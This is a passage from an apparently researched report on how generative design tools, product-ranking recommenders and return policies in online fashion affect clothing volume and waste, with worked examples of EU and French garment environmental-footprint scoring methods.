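The discriminator gives images that resemble real product photographs a realism score near 1, so the second term penalizes images that don't. Raising the penalty's weight, η, produced more realistic images with lower preference scores.

The generated images had an average preference score of 7.68, which is 6.8% higher than the 7.19 for the highest-scoring real items. But the recommender that guided the search also produced the scores, so the gain doesn't show that shoppers would have liked the new designs better. Kang and colleagues could not test them on real users. Their formula leaves out material, durability and waste, but it shows that an engineer can add a second concern to a design objective if a program can calculate it from a picture.

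### Learning from merchants' choices

*Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. A merchant types a description, such as "dress, v-neck, slim-fit, long sleeves", and gets several candidate images. The merchant picks the best ones or changes the description and tries again. The merchant then puts the chosen designs on sale and starts producing a style only if it gets enough orders. Otherwise the merchant can refund the customers.

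Alibaba's generator learns from the merchants' choices. For each group of images, training minimizes a loss that simplifies to

Σₚ log(1 + Σₙ exp(β × (*s*ₚ − *s*ₙ)))

where *p* runs over the images the merchant picked and *n* over those the merchant rejected. The quantity *s* is the generator's squared error in predicting the noise added to an image, minus the error of the original model on the same image. A low *s* means that fine-tuning has made the generator better at producing that image. The loss therefore falls as picked images become easier to produce relative to rejected ones. The constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference.

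Material, durability and waste don't appear in this objective, although they could influence it if merchants considered them when choosing. The system also uses facts about each merchant, such as product style and price level. In one test, merchants from two stores entered the same description of a dress. The generator gave one a minimalist dress with bell sleeves and the other a more luxurious dress with sequins, which that merchant had often chosen before. Sequins are usually plastic and make a dress harder to recycle, but in training they counted only as something the merchant tended to pick.

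Eight fashion professionals rated the generated images slightly below photographs of human designs. For "material quality", the generated images scored 1.52 out of 2 and the photographs 1.63. The raters saw only pictures, so they were judging how good the fabric looked. The largest gap was in craft design, with 1.45 for the generated images and 1.76 for the photographs.

Shoppers clicked on the AI-generated items more often than on human-designed items in the same stores, with click-through rates 17.8% higher in search and 13.4% higher in recommendations. The conversion rate, the share of visits that lead to a purchase, was 17.3% higher. Lin and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the attractive digital models in the pictures, which small shops may struggle to match with their own photographs. The comparison also wasn't randomized, because merchants chose which items to design with AI.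 The percentages therefore don't isolate the effect of better designs.

Other new systems also judge garments by their pictures. *FashionDPO* (2025) describes an outfit generator that learns from the judgments of several AI models instead of merchants. Earlier training methods limited the variety of a generator's designs by penalizing it for proposing an item that matched an outfit but differed from the one in the dataset. *FashionDPO* uses Direct Preference Optimization, which Lin and colleagues extended to groups of images. The standard version is the formula above with one preferred image and one rejected image. Neither the formula nor a picture contains a measure of waste or of how long a garment will last.

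*Dual-Diffusional Generative Fashion Recommendation* (2026) tests image quality, compatibility with the rest of the outfit, fit with the user's taste, and diversity. A clear picture of a flimsy shirt can score as well on image quality as a clear picture of a sturdy one. *DesignBridge* (2026), a system that combines designers' expertise with users' preferences, includes material as a word in the description given to the image generator. Replacing "polyester" with "linen" may change the texture in the picture, but the word comes with no figure for the weight of the cloth or the pollution from making it.

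### Design tools and agents in use

Clothing companies and their suppliers announced several such tools in 2026. In July the British chain New Look adopted Fermat, an AI design platform, as part of a wider move to digital tools (Singsit, 2026, *New Look taps Fermat for AI-driven design capabilities*). In September the French supplier Lectra released Apogy, a cloud platform for product development (Singsit, 2026, *Lectra launches Apogy agentic AI platform for fashion development*). Apogy uses agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by choosing and running other software.

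Style3D, which sells 3D clothing design software, explains the idea more fully in *From AI Generation to AI Action*. A designer might now use one program to generate an image, another to build a 3D garment and a third to manage product information. An agent would connect these steps, using the company's own data on materials and approved designs. Style3D's chief executive, Eric Liu, also argued for agents in *Style3D CEO*, an interview with Ndure (2026). He expects them to bring the industry closer to "instant fashion", in which trend forecasting, design and marketing link directly. People would still approve products and sign contracts.

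Style3D describes the benefits as less manual work and fewer delays, and its article doesn't discuss waste or how many more styles a company might launch. But an agent that takes a design all the way to the factory has information that an image generator lacks, including the bill of materials, which lists everything that goes into a garment. A company could use this to estimate the harm of a design before making it.

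BCG's *The AI-First Fashion Company* predicts that designers will lead teams of AI agents, with one forecasting trends and another generating variations on a design. BCG also reports that Walmart's fashion division uses AI to spot trends and cut production time by up to 18 weeks. The effect on waste depends on whether a company uses the time saved to order later, when it knows more about demand, or to fit more launches into a year.

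### Why cheaper styles can mean lower quality

*Sustainability in the Fast Fashion Industry*, by Long and Nasiry, gives a reason to expect more launches. In their two-period model, a firm sells to customers whose tastes depend partly on an unpredictable trend. Before it knows the trend, the firm chooses the quality of its clothes, the number of styles and the stock of each. In the second period, as Becker explains, it can restock the most popular style, and it drops the others and discards their leftover stock. The environmental impact includes production, leftover stock and the clothes customers later throw away.

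Offering several styles is a hedge, since each additional style raises the chance that one will fit the trend. Part of the tradeoff is that the firm reduces quality. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a firm makes 100 garments of each style in advance, and each style has an independent 50% chance of catching on. If any catch on, customers buy 500 garments of the most popular style and none of the others, so the firm makes another 400 of that style. If none do, the firm sells nothing. A basic garment costs €5 to make and sells for €15, while a better one costs €9 and sells for €20. The table shows the firm's most profitable choice as the cost of designing and launching a style falls.

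| Cost to launch a style | Styles | Quality | Expected garments made | Expected garments sold | Expected leftovers | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | 1 | Better | 300 | 250 | 50 | €1,300 |
| €500 | 2 | Basic | 500 | 375 | 125 | €2,125 |
| €100 | 3 | Basic | 650 | 438 | 212 | €3,012 |

Better quality adds €5 to the price of every garment sold and €4 to the cost of every garment made. With one style, it adds €1,250 in revenue and €1,200 in costs, so it is profitable. With two styles, it would add €1,875 in revenue and €2,000 in costs, because a larger share of the garments would go unsold. Cheaper launches therefore more than double production and lead the firm to switch to lower-quality clothes.

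In Long and Nasiry's fuller model, quality also falls as new styles become cheaper to introduce, and it falls as customers become more sensitive to fashion. Taxes on production and rules on disposal reduce leftover stock in the model but may lower quality further.

A generator makes only part of a launch cheaper. Even if launching a style cost nothing, the firm in the example would still offer three styles, because a fourth would require another 100 garments and add little to the chance of a hit. Small first batches loosen that limit, so cheap design and small-batch production reinforce each other. *The Value of Fast Fashion* reports a similar effect in numerical experiments, where combining quick response with more fashionable design raised profit by roughly twice the sum of the gains from each alone.

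Alibaba's system changes the calculation more fundamentally, because the merchant makes nothing until customers have ordered. If the firm in the example worked this way, with a launch cost of €100, it would offer five styles and sell about 484 garments, all of the better quality. It would have no leftovers and make fewer garments than the firm with three basic styles. Taking orders before production can therefore remove this reason for cutting quality.

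That result assumes customers will pay €5 more for better fabric. On Alibaba they see a generated picture of a dress that nobody has sewn, so they may not be able to judge the fabric's quality. Lin and colleagues also rely on a large number of launches, arguing that merchants can release enough designs to find top sellers, which cover the cost of refunding customers who ordered the rest.

### Novelty as a source of demand

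In Long and Nasiry's model, variety helps a firm offer whatever is in fashion. In *Ultra-Fresh Fashion*, Li Chen, Hau Lee and Shiqing Yao model another effect, in which frequent launches lead people to buy clothes they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Faster design and customers' taste for new things both lead to more launches, more variety and lower prices. Profits rise and customers gain on the whole, but the environment may suffer. The extra buying is closer to Pigou's worry about novelty, and it affects total volume even if every garment sells.

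Yao (2026), in *Ultra-Fresh, Ultra Costly*, estimates that Zara launches about 10,000 items a year and Shein up to about 6,000 a day. Even at the 4,700 a day that Shein reports, it would match Zara's yearly total in a little over two days, though Shein's figure includes each color as a separate item and Zara's may not. Lee told Blumberg (2026), in *How Fast Fashion Stays Fresh — and Adapts to U.S. Tariffs*, that Shein and Temu, a rival marketplace, are not much faster than Zara at making and shipping clothes. Their advantage is designing quickly, partly by using AI to generate thousands of designs. Lee said they flood the market and hope some designs succeed.

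Shein's public statements don't show how many of its garments AI designed. Its founder said in the speech covered by Yicai Global that the company uses digital tools to track trends and takes two to three weeks to go from design to delivery. The company says in its *AI Content Transparency Policy* that it may use AI to create or enhance product photos and videos, which is different from designing garments. Shein's 370 or so in-house designers would each have to complete about 13 styles a day to produce all 4,700 daily styles themselves, but manufacturers and independent designers also contribute, and changing a color takes little work.

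### Missing measurements

Applying either model to generative AI is an inference. An image generator probably lowers the cost of a new style and speeds up design, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of a clothing company's variety, quality or total volume before and after it adopted one. Lin and colleagues had a working system to study but don't report how many garments were made or what share of designs reached production. Blumberg describes a fall in launches and waste after the United States raised tariffs, but that result also comes from running the researchers' model.

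The best available evidence on shoppers' behavior comes from other uses of generative AI. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments that used AI in online retail for tasks such as writing product descriptions. In one comparison, shoppers in the group exposed to the AI spent 2.9% more and were 1.2% more likely to buy. This supports the idea that AI can raise sales, but the experiments did not involve designing clothes.

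A direct test would require a company to introduce a generator in some product lines but not others, and to record the number of styles and garments, the amount of fabric, and a durability score for each style. Clicks and conversion rates would not be enough, since they could rise whether the clothes got better or worse.

### Digital samples and virtual tests

Digital design also has a plausible environmental benefit, because a company that can examine a garment on screen may need fewer physical prototypes. Style3D describes a process that starts with a sketch, a photograph of a fabric or a set of measurements. The software generates the flat pattern pieces, joins them automatically and simulates how the fabric behaves to produce a realistic 3D garment. It then prepares pattern files and instructions for the factory. Lin and colleagues also say their system greatly reduces the need for physical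 prototypes.

Neither Style3D nor Lin and colleagues report how many prototypes were avoided. A rough calculation suggests that the saving is small compared with production. Suppose a style normally needs five sewn samples, and digital ones replace all of them. A company that launches 100 styles then avoids making 500 garments. If it makes 100 to 200 garments in each first batch, as Shein does, launching just three to five additional styles would cancel out the saving. Digital sampling compares better if couriers would have flown the sewn samples between designers and factories, or if the additional styles replace other production.

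Virtual tests could prevent more waste than virtual samples, because they can stop a whole batch from being made. In the earlier example, a company tested 1,000 styles in batches of 150, and the 300 that failed left 22,500 unsold garments. If a test on shoppers had screened out half of those failures before production, the company would have avoided 11,250 unsold garments, or about 1% of the million it made.

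How much of this a company could achieve depends on how it tests the designs. Shoppers can click on a picture without spending anything, and they may be responding to the model or the lighting. A paid order is better evidence of demand, but customers place it before they have felt the fabric or tried the garment on.

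## Ranking products for clicks and sales, and the returns that follow

A shop with two million styles can show a visitor only a few dozen at a time. A ranking model chooses which ones appear, so it influences which garments sell at full price, which end up in clearance and, in a test-and-reorder system, which get a second batch.

### How a shop scores a garment

Large shops usually work in two steps. A fast program picks out some garments that might suit the visitor, and a slower model then scores each of them. In a simple form, the score is

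score = P(click) × P(purchase | click) × margin

P(click) is the estimated probability that this visitor will click on the garment, P(purchase | click) is the probability that a click leads to a purchase, and the margin is the shop's profit on the sale. A shop that mainly wants traffic can rank by P(click) alone, and one that wants revenue can replace the margin with the price.

The model learns from labels, which record what earlier visitors did after seeing a product. Clicks are convenient labels because they are plentiful, but a click may only mean that the picture was striking. Purchases are closer to what the shop wants but harder to attribute to a particular click. If a shopper clicks on a red coat and then buys a blue one, a shop that credits the red coat with the sale will show it to more people who don't want it. *Click A, Buy B* (2025) describes a model that accounts for how the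 clicked and purchased products are related. In a two-week live test against a model that credited the last click, the new model raised the shop's main business measure by 0.25%. The share of sessions in which shoppers bought the item they had first clicked rose by 1.27%.

A mid-sized American fashion retailer used a simpler score to choose the four similar products it displayed beside each garment. Kumar and Hosanagar (2018), in *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand*, give its formula, which counted events over the previous 30 days:

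affinity = 70 × *VV* + 20 × *VB* + 5 × *BB* + 5 × *AB*

*VV* is the number of sessions in which shoppers viewed both products, and *VB* is the number in which they viewed the first and bought the second. *BB* is how often the same person bought both, and *AB* is the number of sessions in which shoppers abandoned the first and bought the second. The formula counted viewing both products 3.5 times as much as viewing one and buying the other. It did not subtract a purchase if the shopper returned the garment.

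### Outcomes that arrive too late

A shop learns about a click within seconds and about most purchases within days. A return can take weeks, and the shop usually never finds out how often the buyer wore a dress or when they threw it away.

Many live tests of ranking models end before the returns come in. *RedMall* (2026), which covers a general online shop, reports a seven-day test in which a new recommender raised the value of sales by 1.08% and the number of daily buyers by 0.95%. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) compared three training targets over 12 days and followed each recommended item from click to cart to purchase. *TrendGen* (2026) tested a fashion system for three months, long enough for most returns to come in. Clicks per display rose by about 8.2%, purchases per visit by 5.61%, revenue per visit by 6.60% and net margin per visit by 6.62%. Net margin included product and shipping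 margins, but the paper's description of it doesn't mention the cost of returns.

New products make the delay worse. In a separate advertising test, *RedMall* considered only items posted in the previous 24 hours, so hardly any could have had a return record. A clothing shop that adds thousands of styles a day has the same problem. It could use similar older products to estimate a new style's return risk, much as it forecasts demand, but it would have to decide to build a model for this.

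### Whether recommendations create purchases or move them

If a recommender only leads people to buy one shirt instead of another, it has little effect on total volume. Kumar and Hosanagar tested this at the American retailer for nine weeks in 2015. They randomly assigned about 870,000 visits to either a version of the website that showed up to four similar products beside each garment or a version that showed none.

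Recommendations shifted some purchases from the product being viewed to the recommended alternatives. For each view of a product's page, sales of that product fell by 1.9% and sales of the recommended products rose by 9%. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) cites larger shifts from the study's published version, a fall of 8.5% and a rise of 24.5%. Visitors also looked at more pages, and combined sales of a product and its recommended alternatives rose by about 11%.

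The 11% probably overstates the effect on the shop as a whole. It is based on each product's own sales plus those of the products recommended beside it, but the recommended products also have their own pages, so the same purchase can be counted twice. Scaled up to the whole shop for a year, the products' own sales alone come to about $47 million, already more than the retailer's online revenue of a little over $40 million. These sales rose about 5%, from $1.13 to $1.19 per product per day, and the number of items bought per visit rose roughly 3%.

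About 85% of the spending that seemed to follow from recommendations would have happened without them. Visitors who saw recommendations went on to spend $0.565 per page view on the similar products, while visitors who saw none found the same products in other ways and spent $0.482 per page view.

Tests at the online marketplace Allegro showed a similar gap. According to *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026), a new model for the unsponsored recommendations on product pages raised the sales linked to them by 8.05% on one platform and 9.35% on the other. The share of visits that ended in a purchase showed no statistically significant change on either (+0.57% and −0.07%). Shoppers may have bought more per visit, but most of the increase could also be purchases they would have made by another route. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* found direct evidence of such switching in an experiment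 with 555,800 customers, who searched more when the home page recommendations were less relevant.

Other experiments found larger effects. *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases* found that personalized recommendations at an online bookseller made visitors 12.4% more likely to buy and raised the value of their baskets by 1.7%. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) reports on seven uses of generative AI at a cross-border retailer, with sales gains of zero to 16.3%, depending on how much the AI added to what the company already did. Each of these experiments measured sales at only one company, so they can't show how many of the extra purchases would otherwise have gone to competitors.

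The gains at the American retailer also went mostly to products that were already well connected by links from other pages. Combined sales rose by 17% among the quarter of products with the strongest network of links and fell slightly among the bottom quarter. Since the shop calculated its links from recent views and purchases, a product with an early lead received more exposure and then more sales. In a test-and-reorder system, those sales would also trigger production.

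### The European case against Shein

A shop can also raise sales by getting people to open its app more often. On February 17, 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Shein under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The Commission had designated Shein a very large online platform in April 2024, which made it subject to the law's strictest rules. This category covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Services Act Shein becomes the latest VLOP to face formal proceedings* (2026). PPC Land's *Shein faces EU probe over child safety failures and addictive design* (2026) reports that the Commission puts Shein's EU users at 145 million.

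Two of the three parts of the European Commission's investigation into Shein concern how the company steers shoppers, and the third concerns illegal products. *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that investigators will examine addictive design, including points and rewards for engagement, and what Shein does to limit the risks. They will also examine whether Shein is open enough about its recommender systems. The Act requires Shein to disclose each system's main parameters and to offer an easily accessible option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

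The Commission's stated concerns are users' well-being and consumer protection, not waste. If Shein loses on transparency, it may have to reveal that it ranks products by likely sales, but it could keep doing so. A list without profiling could still put the best-selling dresses at the top. Limits on rewards might affect total volume more, if the rewards lead people to buy clothes they otherwise wouldn't.

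The Commission has not announced a finding against Shein. Shein said in July that it was cooperating and that the investigation was still at an early stage. In August, *Shein afronta multas potenciales de hasta 3.800 millones solo por sus litigios* (García Ropero, 2026) listed it as one of six open investigations of the company and the one with the largest potential fine. There appears to have been no formal step since.

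Shein's rival Temu has already agreed to change its design under a different set of rules, EU consumer law. According to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), Temu promised in November to stop forcing shoppers to play games such as "spin the wheel" to enter its marketplace, and to drop messages such as "almost sold out" that press people to complete a purchase. The promises cover future versions of its website and app, and national authorities can fine Temu if it breaks them. Comparing European orders before and after the change could give some idea of how much these features add to sales, though Temu is changing its discounts and reviews at the same time.

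### Ranking by what customers keep

Returns are only partly an externality. The shop pays for handling and for the value a garment loses, but not for the pollution from the extra journey or from making clothes that it later destroys. European shoppers return a fifth of the clothes they buy online, and companies destroy an estimated 22–43% of those returns. The return rate can also exclude some unwanted clothes. Shein, for example, reserves the right to refund a customer without asking for the item back.

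A shop can include the costs it does pay by changing the last factor of its score:

score = P(click) × P(purchase | click) × [(1 − *r*) × *m* − *r* × *c*]

Here *r* is the probability of a return, *m* is the profit on a garment the customer keeps, and *c* is the cost of a return. Suppose three garments each sell for €40, with *m* at €20 and *c* at €10. The shop destroys a third of its returns and resells the rest. The table gives invented results for showing each garment 1,000 times.

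| Garment | Clicks | Orders | Returned | Kept | Profit | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathered jacket | 150 | 15 | 6 | 9 | €120 | 2 |
| Fitted dress | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | €250 | 8 |
| Loose dress | 80 | 40 | 8 | 32 | €560 | 3 |

Ranking by clicks puts the jacket first, ranking by expected sales puts the fitted dress first, and ranking by expected kept sales puts the loose dress first. The loose dress earns more than twice the profit of the fitted one, with two thirds fewer returns and 48 journeys to and from customers instead of 75. If a return cost 55% of the price, the low end of the British Fashion Council's estimate, the fitted dress would lose the shop €50 despite selling best.

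Total volume doesn't fall, however. Customers keep or the shop destroys about 33 of the fitted dresses, compared with about 35 of the loose ones. Ranking by kept sales reduces waste per garment worn, but it still rewards the shop for selling more. A charge for environmental harm could go inside the same brackets.

Returns are also an imperfect training label. When a shopper orders a dress in two sizes and keeps the one that fits, the shop records a return rate of 50%. A model trained on such records might rank good products too low or steer shoppers toward loose, stretchy clothes.

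Retailers seem to have published little about return-aware ranking in live shops, so the case for it is mostly this kind of arithmetic. Retailers could test it by randomly assigning visitors to the two rankings, waiting until the return period ends, and comparing how many garments were kept, returned and destroyed under each.

### Tests of size advice

Advice about sizes has a better record. *SizeFlags* (Nestler, Karessli and colleagues, 2021) describes a system Zalando developed to warn shoppers when an article runs large or small. Large A/B tests and continued monitoring showed that it reduced size-related returns in 14 countries.

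Personalized advice, which suggests a size for each shopper, did less well at this. In Zalando's test, it raised the conversion rate by 2.1% but didn't significantly reduce size-related returns. If the share of orders returned stays the same, 2.1% more orders means about 2.1% more returns, even though the tool would count as a success on sales alone.

Even good advice prevents only some returns. Poor fit or style accounts for 70% of returns, so cutting those returns by 10% would lower the overall return rate only from 20% to 18.6%.

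### Whether better-matched clothes get more wear

Defenders of recommenders can reply that a good match can itself reduce waste, because someone who finds the right coat has less reason to send it back, leave it unworn or buy another one next month.

A randomized experiment by Wan and colleagues, apparently at the same American retailer, provides some support. Visitors who saw recommendations bought cheaper products that better fit their tastes. Fit improved more in categories where tastes vary more, such as women's clothing. Recommendations also saved visitors effort, since each extra recommended page they viewed replaced 0.65 category pages and 0.12 search pages.

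But that study estimates "fit" from the affinity scores, which come from what other shoppers viewed and bought together. The estimate doesn't measure whether a dress was comfortable or whether anyone wore it twice. The retailer also chose recommendations by similarity alone, whereas a shop that favors high-margin products or wants to clear old stock might match products to customers less well.

*Information Search and Product Returns Across Mobile and Traditional Online Channels* used transactions from two large online clothing retailers and found that people who shop on mobile devices consider more products and return less of what they buy. This fits the idea that seeing more options leads to better choices, but the study didn't test a recommender, and mobile shoppers may differ from others in ways that are hard to correct for.

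Shoppers also don't wear everything they keep. Some keep a €10 top they dislike because posting it back is too much trouble. If recommendations lead shoppers to buy 103 garments instead of 100, the better matches have to prevent three later purchases to bring total volume back to its earlier level. A nine-week experiment can't show whether that happens.

*From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) proposes that fashion shops learn from what happens after a purchase, and its planned tests include a measure of reuse. It specifies in advance which results would count against the proposal, but the benefit is still a hypothesis. A shop could test it by following customers in a randomized trial for a year or two, comparing everything each group bought and returned, and asking a sample of customers what they still wore.

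## Measuring the harm of a garment

To count the harm of a dress, a shop's software needs a number for it. That number usually comes from a life-cycle assessment, an account of a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. Two official methods for clothing came out in 2025, the EU's product footprint rules and a French score called the environmental cost. Both adjust for how long people are likely to wear a garment, but they predict this from different evidence.

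### One T-shirt, from cotton field to disposal

An assessor first works out how much material and energy each stage uses. *Guidance Note for Calculating the Product Environmental Footprint* (Poirier and Martin, 2025) gives the standard quantities behind the French score. The table applies them to a 170-gram cotton T-shirt.

| Stage | Output | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cotton | 276 g of fiber | Included in the figure for cotton |
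| Spinning | 243 g of yarn | 0.9 kWh of electricity |
| Knitting | 230 g of fabric | 0.6 kWh of electricity |
| Bleaching, dyeing and finishing | 230 g of finished fabric | 0.5 kWh of electricity, 3.6 kWh of heat |
| Cutting and sewing | 170 g T-shirt | 0.4 kWh of electricity |
| Washing, drying and ironing | 45 washes | 3.5 kWh of electricity |

The shirt needs 276 grams of cotton because spinning loses 12% of the fiber, knitting about 5% and cutting 15%, and the method adds another 15% for deadstock. The assessor also includes transport and disposal, then looks up the emissions, water use and pollution that each quantity causes in the country concerned and adds them up.

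*Product Environmental Footprint Category Rules (PEFCR) Apparel and Footwear* (Technical Secretariat of the PEFCR for Apparel and Footwear, 2025) gives the EU's rules for measuring a garment's environmental harm. The average T-shirt sold in Europe weighs 170 grams and is 70% cotton. It causes 0.196 kg of CO2-equivalent emissions per wear, or about 8.8 kg over 45 wears. Laundry accounts for about a tenth of that, and most of the rest comes from producing the materials and making the shirt.

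The water figure is 0.711 cubic meters per wear, or 32 over the shirt's life, and laundry accounts for only 2% of it. The method gives more weight to water from places where it is scarce. The lifetime figure is about 12 times the European Parliament's often-quoted 2,700 liters for a cotton T-shirt, but the two measure different things, because the Parliament's figure is an unweighted volume of fresh water.

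The same garment can also get different results when the background data changes. Nos Gestes Climat, a French carbon footprint calculator, takes its clothing data from the tool behind the French score. Nos Gestes Climat's *Textile* explains that a newer version of the background data made clothing footprints much larger. The older version contained a patch for errors in a farming database, and the patch had also altered unrelated entries. Removing it raised the figure for organic cotton by 35%. The calculator's developers went back to the older data, which French regulations also use.

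### The EU rules and harm per wear

The European Commission's *New EU rules for measuring environmental impact of clothes and shoes* (2025) welcomed the footprint rules in June 2025. Companies may use them internally as they like, but must follow them in full if they publish the results. The rules cover 16 kinds of environmental harm and measure each one per use, meaning one day on which someone wears the garment:

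harm per wear = (harm from making, moving and discarding) / wears + harm from laundry per wear

wears = default wears × durability multiplier × repair multiplier

The default number of wears is 45 for a T-shirt, 70 for trousers and 100 for a coat. Laboratory tests for faults such as holes, fading and loss of shape set the durability multiplier, which runs from 0.67 to 1.45. An untested garment usually gets 0.67. The repair multiplier runs from 1 to 1.15 and depends on the cost of a repair relative to the garment's price, and on whether the brand offers spare parts, repairs and instructions.

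These multipliers can reverse a ranking. Suppose that making a thin T-shirt causes 6 kg of emissions, that making a dense one causes 9 kg, and that laundry adds 0.02 kg per wear to each.

| Assumption | Thin T-shirt, per wear | Dense T-shirt, per wear |
|---|---|---|
| Both last 45 wears | 0.15 kg | 0.22 kg |
| Thin lasts 30 wears, dense lasts 65 | 0.22 kg | 0.16 kg |
| Both owners stop after 30 wears | 0.22 kg | 0.32 kg |

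The second row uses the lowest and highest durability multipliers. The dense shirt does less harm per wear if people wear it more than 1.5 times as often as the thin one, and the rules can credit it with more than twice as many wears. But the thin shirt might get the lowest multiplier only because its maker didn't pay for the tests.

The case in the third row is realistic. A working group reviewed 17 consumer studies for the EU rules and attributed 37% of discarded clothes and shoes to wear, 28% to poor fit, and 35% to owners no longer valuing them. Laboratory tests address only the first reason. The group also considered the size of a brand's range, how often it changes its collection and how heavily it discounts, but the Technical Secretariat left these out until there is proof that they affect how long people wear clothes. Range size matters only for an exemption, which gives an untested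 garment a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.67 if the brand makes fewer than 1,000 units of it and no more than 500 such products a year in that category. Shein's range is far too large to qualify, although its first batches are small enough.

The default lifetimes are uncertain, as the rules state. The *Stakeholder Joint Statement on Durability in the A&F PEFCR* (2024) objects that the defaults of 40 to 100 wears cover roughly one season and do not account for material. Transition Pathways' *EU introduces science-based rules* reports similar complaints from the European leather, wool and fur industries. These industries would benefit from longer assumed lifetimes, but they are right that the choice of lifetime matters. *Durability in fashion* (Costanzo, 2026) attributes more of fashion's footprint to short garment lifetimes than to small inefficiencies in production.

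### The French score and the size of a brand's range

The French score does count variety. Since October 2025, a brand that publishes an environmental score for clothing in France has had to follow an official method. The legal basis is JORF's *Arrêté du 6 septembre 2025 relatif à la signalétique* (2025), an order in France's official gazette. The method combines the same 16 kinds of harm into points:

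points = 1,000,000 × Σ (weight × harm / normalization) + microfiber points + exported-waste points

environmental cost = points / *C*

*C* = 0.67 + 0.78 × (0.5 × range index + 0.5 × repair index)

The normalization figure for each harm is the world's yearly total divided by the world's population. For climate change, it is 7,553 kg of CO2-equivalent per person, and the weight is 21.06%. The average European T-shirt causes 8.8 kg of CO2-equivalent emissions, which adds 1,000,000 × 0.2106 × 8.8 / 7,553, or about 246 points.

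*C* is the durability coefficient, which has the same limits as the EU's durability multiplier but does not include physical durability. The range index is 1 for a brand with fewer than 1,000 styles in a market segment such as womenswear, 0.5 at 7,000 styles and 0 above 16,000, and it changes linearly between those points. Each color counts as a separate style.

The repair index is 1 if an average repair costs less than 33% of the garment's price, and 0 if it costs more than the garment. For a large company, this comparison makes up two thirds of the index, and the other third depends on whether the company offers a certified repair service.

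The average European T-shirt again shows how the formula works. Making, moving and discarding it comes to about 1,118 points. Microfibers add 66 and exported waste adds 42, for a total of 1,226. Laundry adds another 98. These points are approximate, because an official calculation would use French data and double the estimated toxicity of organic chemicals. The coefficient doesn't affect the laundry points, because the method assumes that people wash a longer-lasting shirt more often. The score is therefore 1,226 / *C* + 98.

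| Who sells the T-shirt | Styles in the segment | Price | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small brand | 500 | €40 | 1.45 | 940 |
| Large chain, no repair service | 900 | €15 | 1.19 | 1,130 |
| Large chain, no repair service | 7,000 | €15 | 0.99 | 1,330 |
| Large chain, no repair service | 20,000 | €15 | 0.80 | 1,630 |
| Large chain, no repair service | 20,000 | €8 | 0.67 | 1,930 |

The same shirt from the same factory scores twice as high at the bottom of the table as at the top. Changing only the range size moves the score of the large chain's €15 shirt from 1,130 to 1,630. Including this score in an optimizer's objective would favor launching fewer styles, which none of the objectives described so far does.

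The French method treats a wide product range as a sign that people will soon stop wearing a garment, a link that the EU working group considered plausible but unproven. It also assigns every brand the same 15% for deadstock, so a company that reduces its unsold stock through better forecasting doesn't improve its score. The EU rules instead require each company to use its own share of unsold products.

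Published scores are mostly lower than those in the table. *Benchmarking tool*, from the software company Waro, covers 23,491 products from 52 brands whose scores Waro submitted to the French government's portal. T-shirts and polo shirts average 816 points, with a median of 684, and the best quarter score 495 or less. Differences in data and shirt weight probably explain some of the gap, but brands also choose whether to take part.

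The average durability coefficient in Waro's data is 1.16. Nos Gestes Climat's *Indice de durabilité moyen* instead estimated how often people wear their clothes, from the number they buy and keep, and got an average of 0.91. Either the brands in Waro's data sell unusually long-lasting clothes, or the formula overstates their clothes' durability.

The French method may still change. *Webinaire de lancement coût environnemental vêtements* (2025) shows that the government dropped a third durability criterion after feedback from the European Commission. That criterion rewarded brands for displaying where they made a garment. ADEME, France's environment agency, collected further comments until June 30, 2026, through *Co-creation with stakeholders Method for calculating the environmental labelling of textiles* (2026).

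### Weights, averages and missing data

Combining harms into one score requires judging how much each one matters. The EU gives pollution that poisons freshwater life a weight of 1.92%, while France gives it 21.06%. For the average T-shirt, that pollution makes up 3% of the EU's combined score and about 18% of the French points before the extras for microfibers and exports. The two methods could easily rank two shirts in opposite orders. The EU rules don't let companies use the combined score in consumer advertising, so companies have to report at least the four most important harms separately.

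Most brands also don't know exactly how their suppliers make their clothes. Under the EU rules, a company has to know nearly all of a garment's materials by weight and how much of its stock travels by air. It has to report the factories' technology and energy sources only if its suppliers provide them. Otherwise, it uses standard data, so a brand whose dye works is dirtier than average has little reason to press its suppliers for the details. In March 2026, the industry was still discussing whether companies were ready to apply the rules, according to Cascale's *Industry Experts Explore Future of Apparel & Footwear PEFCR in Madrid* (2026).

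The French method uses unfavorable defaults to discourage brands from withholding information about durability. If a brand gives no range size, price or repair service, the method assumes 100,000 styles, a low price and no repairs. A T-shirt then gets the minimum durability coefficient of 0.67, and a pair of trousers gets about 0.79. For wastewater, however, the method uses fixed national figures. It assumes that 37% of the chemicals in a dye works' wastewater reach rivers and lakes in India and Bangladesh, 19% in China and 5% in Europe. A Bangladeshi factory with an excellent treatment plant gets the same 37% as one that dumps its waste untreated, so a purchasing program that used this score would have no reason to prefer the cleaner factory. The guidance also gives two figures for North America, 5% in the main text and 37% in an appendix.

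Averages were also central to the dispute over the Higg Materials Sustainability Index, which scores materials such as cotton and polyester on the harm of producing them. The index came from the Sustainable Apparel Coalition, an industry group now called Cascale. In June 2022 the Norwegian Consumer Authority found that the outdoor brand Norrøna had misled shoppers by using the index to advertise organic cotton T-shirts, and it warned H&M against similar claims. A global average for organic cotton couldn't show how farmers had grown the cotton in a particular shirt. The coalition then paused its program of labels for shoppers.

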